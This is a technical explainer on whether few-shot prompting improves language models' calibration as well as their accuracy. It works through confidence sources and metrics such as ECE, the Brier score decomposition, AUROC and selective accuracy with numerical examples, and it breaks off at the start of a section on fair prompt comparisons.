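# Does few-shot prompting improve the calibration of language models as well as their accuracy?

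## Few-shot prompting, confidence and calibration explained

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before a question in a language model's prompt. This changes the text the model reads but not its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the method popular with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more.

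An answer can also come with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that users read as the model's probability of being right. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the model is right. Adding examples sometimes improves both accuracy and calibration, and sometimes improves accuracy but worsens calibration. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, observed both outcomes in Meta's LLaMA-30B after adding one example. On AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy rose from 37% to 83% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.261 to 0.043. On SST-2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 61% to 93%, but the gap roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, it fell back to 0.080.

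Few-shot prompting does not always improve even accuracy. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and only partly recovered with more. The effect on calibration also depends on how the model's confidence is measured, because different methods can give different values for the same answer.

### One question, three prompts

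A zero-shot prompt gives the task and the question but no solved examples:

```
Answer the question with a number.

Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch
and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts *k* solved examples before the same question. Here *k* is 2:

```
Answer each question with a number.

Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with
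3 balls in each. How many balls does he have now?
Answer: 11

Question: A shelf holds 15 books. Someone takes 4 away
and adds 1. How many books are on the shelf?
Answer: 12

Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch
and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?
Answer:
```

A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write out its reasoning before the answer. One way to get this is to put reasoning into the solved examples:

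```
Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with
3 balls in each. How many balls does he have now?
Answer: Roger starts with 5 balls. Two cans of 3 balls
add 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11.
```

Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch
and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?
Answer:
```

The apple and tennis-ball questions are adapted from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the technique. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 when the solved example contains only a final number, but correctly answers 9 when the example includes the steps.

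Chain-of-thought prompting does not need examples, though. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding "Let's think step by step" just before the answer is enough to make large models reason in writing. This takes less work to set up than few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which requires people to write out worked reasoning for each type of task, a limitation that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. "Few-shot" and "chain-of-thought" are therefore separate choices. Someone who compares the first prompt above with the third has changed both at once, and cannot tell which change affected the result.

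Researchers do not agree on how many examples count as "a few". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window, and treated one example as a separate setting. Zhang and colleagues used at most eight. Examples show both how to solve a problem and what form the answer should take. An instruction alone may leave the form unclear, which is why Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting was "unfairly hard" in some cases.

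### Where the confidence comes from

Suppose the model answers the apple question with "9". The invented numbers below show how this answer can have three different confidences.

Token-probability confidence is the probability a language model assigns to its answer as it generates it. The model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. If it gives "9" a probability of 0.62 at the point where the answer begins, and "27" a probability of 0.21, the confidence in "9" is 0.62. When an answer has several tokens, researchers have to choose how to combine their probabilities. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) average the log-probabilities over the whole response, so that long answers do not look uncertain merely because they are long.

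Differences in wording can also make a model's confidence look too low. If "9", "nine" and "9 apples" are all correct, the model's probability is split among them, so the probability of any one understates its confidence in the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by giving the model lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. For open-ended questions, they added a second step that asked the model whether a proposed answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True), as the confidence.

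Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when the prompt asks for it. If the prompt adds "Give the probability that your answer is correct", the model might reply "9, 95%". The prompt can also ask for words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, instead took the value of each phrase from a survey of 123 people. Tao and colleagues offered no list of phrases and had a second model score the hedging in the response, such as "probably" or "might".

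Consistency confidence is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Suppose the model answers the apple question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and seven replies are "9", two are "27" and one is "29". The confidence in "9" is then 0.7. The idea grew out of a method for raising accuracy, which samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer as the final one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) noted that agreement among the samples is also useful as an estimate of uncertainty. Replies have to be grouped by meaning, so that "nine apples" counts as "9". Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judge which answers were equivalent.

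The confidence measures available to a user depend on their access to the model. Token probabilities are always available when the weights are open, but a closed model's provider has to return them, and fewer now do. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI reasoning models such as o3 lists them as unsupported, and *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that users cannot get them from the newest release in several closed-model families. Stated and consistency confidence need only the model's text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) counts one call for stated confidence and *k* calls for consistency, where *k* is the number of samples (not the number of examples in the prompt). Microsoft's page also lists temperature, the usual control for randomness, as unsupported, so users of those models can repeat a question but cannot choose how varied the replies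 will be.

The source of a confidence score can affect calibration as much as the prompt does. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues found an average calibration error of 0.140 when they took confidence from repeated sampling and 0.068 when they asked the model to state it. They call the first the model's "conditional probability", but they estimated it from ten samples, so it is a consistency confidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images, sampling instead gave better calibration than stated confidence. A claim that examples improved "the model's calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it names the source of the confidence.

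### What calibration means

If a model gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

Examples in the prompt can change a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so calibration can improve or worsen. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B was underconfident on AGNews with no examples, with a mean confidence of 0.214 and an accuracy of 0.37. One example raised confidence to 0.821 and accuracy to 0.83, which nearly closed the gap. If confidence had risen to 0.95 instead, the model would have been overconfident despite the same gain in accuracy.

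Calibration doesn't measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. In an extreme example from Tian and colleagues, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Conversely, a model that reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but is badly overconfident if it is often wrong.

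Prompting can affect calibration and discrimination differently. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers, giving more examples mainly improved calibration and did less for discrimination. Tao and colleagues found that, across 80 models, the two were generally only weakly related, and almost unrelated when they measured confidence from hedging language.

People who act on a model's stated confidence need to know both its accuracy and its calibration. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) lists abstention, routing, human review and risk-sensitive deployment as uses of stated confidence. Suppose a company lets a model answer 1,000 customer questions and sends any answer with a confidence below 80% to an employee. With a zero-shot prompt, the model is right on 700 questions. 600 answers clear the threshold, with a mean confidence of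 90%, and 90% of them are right, so 60 wrong answers reach customers. The company then adds examples to the prompt, and the model is right on 800 questions, but its confidence rises faster than its accuracy. Now 900 answers clear the threshold, with a mean confidence of 95%, but only 85% of them are right, so 135 wrong answers reach customers. A company that checked only accuracy would miss this increase. The new prompt might still be an improvement if employees' time is expensive enough, but the company would need to adjust the threshold.

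### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The effect of few-shot prompting also depends on the type of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever it reads. Solved examples are a natural way to show it that an answer should come next and what form that answer should take.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. This extra training often worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the average calibration error by 0.131. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

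Tao and colleagues also tested Qwen3, but found that the instruction-tuned versions were *better* calibrated than the base versions, for both token-probability and stated confidence. The two studies measured token-probability confidence differently, which probably explains part of the conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of the answer letter directly after the question, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged over a whole response that included some reasoning, on a harder test.

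Reasoning models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Microsoft says that OpenAI's reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which count towards the output but do not appear in the reply. Since a zero-shot prompt to a reasoning model already produces much of the reasoning that chain-of-thought prompts were designed to produce, results from older models on the effect of adding reasoning may not apply.

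### A second meaning of "calibration"

Much of the few-shot literature uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean correcting a prompt's bias towards certain labels in order to raise accuracy. The best-known example, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), showed that GPT-3 tends to favour answers that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common in training text. Reordering four examples could move accuracy on SST-2 from 54% to 93%. To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the film review with the string "N/A", which an unbiased model should rate as 50% positive and 50% negative. With one prompt, GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. Their "contextual calibration" adjusts the output probabilities to cancel this bias, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

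Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that this goal is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy, but later work kept the name. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later methods of the same kind, including domain-context calibration and batch calibration, alongside work on confidence. Zhang and colleagues had to state that they were not using the word in Zhao's sense. A paper with calibration for few-shot learning in its title may report only accuracy, and so provide no evidence about whether the model's confidence can be trusted.

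## Measuring calibration separately from accuracy

Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both. But the published reports they checked for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, gave dozens of benchmark results and no calibration scores.

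The available measures can disagree about whether a prompt has helped, and a small invented example makes this easy to see. A model answers the same 100 questions with a zero-shot prompt and then with a few-shot prompt:

| Prompt | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| Few-shot | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |
| Few-shot | 0.75 | 40 | 23 |

The examples raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. They also give the model two levels of confidence where it had one.

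### Signed gap and expected calibration error

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for $N$ answers

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 with the zero-shot prompt. With the few-shot prompt, mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, so the gap is 0.87 − 0.80 = +0.07 and the model is overconfident.

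The signed gap gives the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and gets 70% right in each half. Its signed gap is zero, although its confidence is 0.2 too high in the first half and 0.2 too low in the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers. In the usual version, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) set out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the range from 0 to 1 is cut into bins of equal width. ECE is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each:

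$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The half-and-half model has an ECE of 0.2. In the main example, the zero-shot prompt has an ECE of 0. With the few-shot prompt, the answers given with 0.95 confidence are perfectly calibrated, because 57 of the 60 are correct. The answers given with 0.75 confidence are correct only 57.5% of the time, a gap of 0.175. These make up 40% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.07.

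ECE can never be smaller than the absolute signed gap. The signed gap is the weighted sum of the bins' gaps with their signs kept, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\text{signed gap}| = \Bigl|\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when no bins err in opposite directions, as with the few-shot prompt here. Otherwise ECE is larger, so when a paper gives only mean confidence and accuracy, the gap between them is the minimum ECE, whatever the bins. For LLaMA-30B's zero-shot run on AGNews, that minimum is 0.37 − 0.214 = 0.156. Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.261, so some bins must have erred in opposite directions.

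### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The few-shot total is 13.85, for a Brier score of 0.1385. Every zero-shot answer adds 0.25, right or wrong, so the zero-shot Brier score is 0.25.

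A better Brier score can come from better calibration, better discrimination or simply more right answers. A decomposition that weather forecasters have long used separates these, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it step by step. Take all the answers with the same confidence $p_k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

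The first term on the right is the group's squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence were exactly right. Let $w_k$ be the group's share of all answers and $\bar{y}$ the overall accuracy. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) - \sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

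Reliability, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, is like ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, measures discrimination, and is high when answers at some confidence levels are right much more often than answers at others. Uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, depends only on accuracy.

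For the few-shot prompt:

- Reliability is 0.4 × 0.175² = 0.01225.
- Resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.575 − 0.80)² = 0.03375.
- Uncertainty is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

So the Brier score is 0.01225 − 0.03375 + 0.16 = 0.1385. For the zero-shot prompt, reliability and resolution are both 0 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25. The rise in accuracy lowers the uncertainty term by 0.09, which is most of the total improvement of 0.1115.

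The uncertainty term can also penalize a better prompt. It peaks when accuracy is 50%, so on hard questions, where examples might raise accuracy from 30% to 50%, it grows from 0.21 to 0.25. The Brier score can then get worse even though the model answers more questions correctly and is no worse calibrated. One remedy is to use the uncertainty term as a baseline, since it equals the Brier score a prompt would get if its confidence were always equal to its accuracy. In the example, the zero-shot prompt's score equals its baseline of 0.25, while the few-shot prompt's score is 13% better than its baseline (0.1385 against 0.16).

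*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Replacing the few-shot prompt's 0.75 with the true rate of 0.575 would lower its Brier score to 0.12625. The reduction of 0.01225 is the reliability term, and the difference between 0.12625 and 0.16 is the resolution term. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A prompt that raises resolution therefore makes an improvement that rescaling the confidence afterwards could not.

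Real systems can have high resolution but poor calibration. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several sources of confidence, including an extra output layer that produces a confidence score. That layer had the highest resolution of any method, 0.064, but a reliability error of 0.07. These roughly cancel in the formula, which makes its Brier score no better than that of a constant.

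The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the answers in a group have the same confidence value. Binning can group answers with different values, which leaves a small discrepancy. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten bins, the discrepancy for stated confidence was 0.003 to 0.006. A difference between two prompts may be no larger than that.

### AUROC and selective accuracy

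AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The few-shot prompt produces 80 right and 20 wrong answers, which make 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs, and the two are tied in 57 × 3 + 23 × 17 = 562. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (969 + 281) / 1,600 = 0.78. With the zero-shot prompt every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5.

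AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so subtracting 0.2 from every value would change ECE but not AUROC. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing scores on different scales, but it can't be used to check whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

Selective accuracy is closer to how people use confidence. It is the accuracy on the answers a system keeps when it keeps only the most confident ones. Coverage, $c$, is the share it keeps:

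$$\text{selective accuracy}(c) = \frac{1}{cN}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } cN} y_i$$

At 60% coverage, the 60 answers kept from the few-shot prompt are those with a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are right. The zero-shot prompt gives no basis for choosing which 60 answers to keep, so about half of those kept will be right. Fixing coverage ensures that both prompts are compared on the same number of answers, which a fixed confidence threshold like the one in the customer-service example does not.

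### When ECE gives the wrong impression

A second invented case shows the opposite. A model reports 0.9 confidence on every question under both prompts, and the few-shot examples raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%. The table compares the two cases.

| Measure | First example, zero-shot | First example, few-shot | Second example, zero-shot | Second example, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
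| Mean confidence | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.07 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.01225 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.03375 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1385 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selective accuracy at 60% coverage | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

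In the first example, ECE and two related measures, the signed gap and the reliability term, get worse. Accuracy, the Brier score, resolution, AUROC and selective accuracy all improve. Most users would prefer the few-shot prompt because it identifies 60 answers that they can nearly always trust. The zero-shot prompt has a perfect ECE but, like the yes-or-no guesser that Tian and colleagues describe, gives users little help in choosing which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case.

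In the second example, ECE falls by two-thirds because accuracy rises towards the model's unchanged confidence, although the model has learned nothing about its own errors. The Brier score nearly halves too, so it is also misleading here unless one checks its resolution term, which stays at zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a model that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. Since few-shot prompts often raise accuracy, and many models are overconfident to begin with, some improvement in ECE is to be expected even if the examples do not change the model's confidence.

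AUROC can also mislead, because a better prompt changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, all with confidence 0.8, and gives 20 malformed answers, which count as wrong, with confidence 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.75. Few-shot examples then teach it the format, and it gets those last 20 questions right with confidence 0.8. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and ECE falls from 0.06 to 0, but AUROC drops to 0.5, even though the model's confidence in the other 80 answers hasn't changed. AUROC drops because the low-confidence errors are gone, and the remaining errors have the same confidence as the right answers.

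### What all these measures miss

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that even a method with good calibration and discrimination can be a poor guide to whether an individual answer is right. They simulated questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence. One always returned 0.5 and got an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5, the same as the zero-shot prompt above. Another returned the chance that an answer to that question would be right, without looking at the answer. It got seemingly good scores of 0.01, 0.17 and 0.83 on the same measures, but could not tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

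They therefore proposed three further measures, none of which requires knowing which answers are right. Robustness is high if confidence in an answer stays the same when someone rewords the prompt. Stability is high if different wordings of the same answer get similar confidence. Sensitivity is high if answers with different meanings get different confidence.

They then tested five sources of confidence on nine models, using questions from four datasets. P(True), the model's check of its own answer, had the best average AUROC, at 0.774. Yet its value for one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across ten rewordings of the instruction. Stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 when they reworded the request. A separate model trained to predict correctness had the best average Brier score, 0.211, but its sensitivity was lower than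 that of random numbers. Methods with better Brier scores did tend to be more robust, so the usual measures partly reflect the problem.

Xia and colleagues reworded instructions without adding or removing examples. Their results show that wording alone can change a model's confidence, but not how few-shot prompts affect it. A difference in confidence between zero-shot and few-shot prompts may therefore come partly from wording, and the comparison should be designed to account for this.

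### How bins change ECE

ECE depends on how one groups the answers. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that grouping can only hide calibration error: the error of the binned confidences is never larger than the true error, because mistakes in opposite directions within a bin cancel. Putting all the answers in a single bin is the extreme case, and ECE then equals the absolute signed gap. For one image classifier, they found that the customary 15 bins suggested a calibration error of about 0.02, when finer bins revealed at least twice that. (They used a root-mean-square version of the error, but found the same pattern with ECE.)

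A small number of questions creates the opposite problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. If such a model gives 100 answers at 0.5 confidence, the number it gets right will differ from 50 by about 4 on average, for an ECE of 0.04. If the 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only ten, and chance alone will produce an ECE of around 0.1. The rise from 0 to 0.07 in the first example would therefore be weak evidence of worse calibration if it came from a real run of 100 questions.

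Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts $q(1-q)/(n-1)$ from each group's squared gap, where $n$ is the number of answers in the group. For the few-shot prompt, this lowers the reliability term from 0.01225 to 0.0093. The correction matters most when there are many groups or few answers.

The choice of bins usually affects the size of ECE more than the ranking. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE for three versions of a model's confidence under five binning rules. The original version's ECE ranged from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty, but the three versions ranked the same under all five rules. ECEs should therefore be compared only when they were computed with the same bins, whether they come from two prompts or two papers.

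Some researchers let the data choose the bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure that takes as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, do away with bins. Each answer's error, confidence minus outcome, is spread over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve (a kernel, $K_h$), and smooth ECE is the total size of what remains after overlapping errors have cancelled:

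$$\text{smooth ECE} = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(t, p_i)\,(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The width of the curve, $h$, takes over the role of the bin width, and their method sets it automatically.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a tiny change in confidence can make ECE jump, a problem that smoothing fixes. Suppose that, of the 100 zero-shot answers at 0.5, the right ones had a confidence of 0.501 instead and the wrong ones 0.499. No user could notice the difference, but with a bin edge at 0.5, all the right answers would fall in one bin and all the wrong ones in another, and ECE would rise from 0 to 0.499. Smooth ECE would stay close to zero because the curves around 0.499 and 0.501 overlap almost completely.

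ECE and smooth ECE can differ a good deal on real models, so papers should specify which they used. Across the nine models Xia and colleagues tested, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.384 and an average smooth ECE of 0.291.

### When a model uses only a few confidence values

Stated confidence makes the binning problem worse, because models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Most bins are then empty or nearly so, and ECE depends on which of the common values fall in the same bin. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU questions, ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. When Dai and Wang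 prompted for a confidence from 0 to 20 instead, the difference between the two ECEs fell from 0.031 to 0.006.

Bin edges also need care. With ten equal bins, a confidence of exactly 90% falls on a boundary. The convention of Guo and colleagues groups it with the 80s, while code that rounds the other way groups it with 95% and 100%. When there are only a few distinct values, it is simpler to treat each as its own group, as in the examples above. Errors at different confidence values then can't cancel within a group, and the Brier split is exact.

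Using only a few confidence values lowers selective accuracy because a system can set its threshold only between values that the model uses. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B stated eight different values on the film reviews of SST-2, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues then replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced 630 distinct values, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers.

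Having few distinct confidence values can also distort summary scores. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, a popular summary, averages selective accuracy over all coverages. Many implementations draw a straight line between available thresholds. The few-shot prompt above has selective accuracies of 95% at 60% coverage and 80% at full coverage, so a straight line implies 87.5% at 80% coverage, but no threshold gives that coverage. A user who reached it by keeping a random half of the answers with confidence 0.75 could expect only 85.6%.

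Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for drawing the curve with steps instead of lines, and the choice changed their ranking of five methods. Consistency confidence from four samples, which can take at most four values, came first with lines, scoring 0.808, but last with steps, scoring 0.683. Token-probability confidence, which has many distinct values, scored 0.723 both ways. Anyone comparing different sources of confidence by this area should check whether the code uses steps or lines. Reporting selective accuracy at a coverage that both prompts can reach avoids the issue.

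### ECE after temperature scaling

Some miscalibration is easy to remove. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced, divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before they become probabilities. For a single confidence $p$, the new value is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it away. Researchers choose $T$ on labelled questions, usually to minimise log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. They then measure ECE on other questions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results before and after applying $T$, to separate a general tendency towards over- or underconfidence from calibration errors that a single $T$ cannot fix.

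In the second invented example, the few-shot prompt appears much better calibrated before scaling, with an ECE of 0.1 against 0.3. A $T$ of 5.4 lowers the zero-shot prompt's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, and a $T$ of 1.6 lowers the few-shot prompt's from 0.9 to 0.8. Both prompts then have an ECE of 0, so a single constant for each prompt removes the whole difference in calibration. AUROC is still 0.5 for both.

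In the first example, temperature scaling does not reduce ECE. Only the answers at 0.75 are overconfident, but a single $T$ lowers the confidence of those at 0.95 too. If we fit $T$ to the same 100 answers for simplicity, the best value for log loss is 1.23. This lowers the two confidences to 0.71 and 0.92, and ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.074.

Users can judge from ECE before scaling whether to trust a model's confidence scores as given. ECE after scaling is a better guide for a developer who will correct those scores anyway. The best prompt by one measure may not be the best by the other, so researchers who report only one should state which.

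### A rise in confidence in an epilepsy study

Papers sometimes report a rise in confidence as a benefit of few-shot prompting, but higher confidence alone doesn't show whether calibration improved. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures. For each description, the models gave the likelihood that the seizure began in each of seven brain regions. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, five solved examples raised average confidence by 13.75%, and examples that included an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%.

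Dani and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the seven likelihoods are. They computed the entropy of the likelihoods (a measure of how evenly they are spread), divided it by its maximum, and subtracted the result from 1. A model that always puts 100% on one region scores 1, even if it always picks the wrong region. The score is also not on the same scale as accuracy. A model that gives 70% to one region and 5% to each of the other six scores 0.41, although it would be perfectly calibrated if its first choice were right 70% of the time. Subtracting accuracy from this score would therefore not give a meaningful signed gap.

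Dani and colleagues say that high confidence does not guarantee correctness, and they measure calibration separately, with a Brier score. That score improved with better prompts, most of all with the specialist's reasoning and with repeated sampling. But the models' F1 score, a measure of how well they classify, also rose, by a median of 6.49% with plain examples and 9.49% with the specialist's reasoning. A Brier score can improve a lot because the model is right more often, as the second invented example shows, so without the three terms a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

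### What to report, and how to read it

For each prompt, a comparison should give at least these measures:

- accuracy and mean confidence, which together give the signed gap
- ECE, with the binning rule and whether it comes before or after temperature scaling
- the Brier score with its three terms
- AUROC
- selective accuracy at one coverage, chosen in advance
- the number of distinct confidence values, if the model states its confidence or the confidence comes from a few samples.

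All of these measures come from the same list of confidences and outcomes, so the extra ones require no further calls to the model. The next table gives the likely meaning of each pattern when a few-shot prompt has raised accuracy and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

| ECE | AUROC | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Calibration and discrimination have both improved. |
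| Falls | Unchanged | Accuracy may simply have moved closer to confidence. If mean confidence has hardly changed, the model is no better at flagging its errors. |
| Falls | Falls | The examples may have removed errors that were easy to spot, or pushed the model towards a single confidence value. Selective accuracy shows whether users lose by it. |
| Rises | Rises | Confidence has become more informative but less accurate as a number. The few-shot prompt is probably the better one if someone can recalibrate it. |
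| Rises | Unchanged or falls | The model is right more often, but its confidence is a worse guide than before. Any threshold set for the old prompt needs checking. |
| Unchanged | Any | The signed gap may have changed direction. Going from −0.1 to +0.1 can leave ECE the same while turning an underconfident model into an overconfident one. |

Higher accuracy can lower ECE by bringing accuracy closer to the model's confidence. If ECE falls without a rise in accuracy, either the confidence values have changed or the model is answering a different set of questions correctly.

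## Setting up a fair comparison between prompts

Adding solved examples to a prompt changes a model's output in several ways at once. Most of these changes can raise or lower the model's confidence without making that confidence a better predictor of its errors, so a fair comparison has to hold the changes fixed or measure them.

### What examples change

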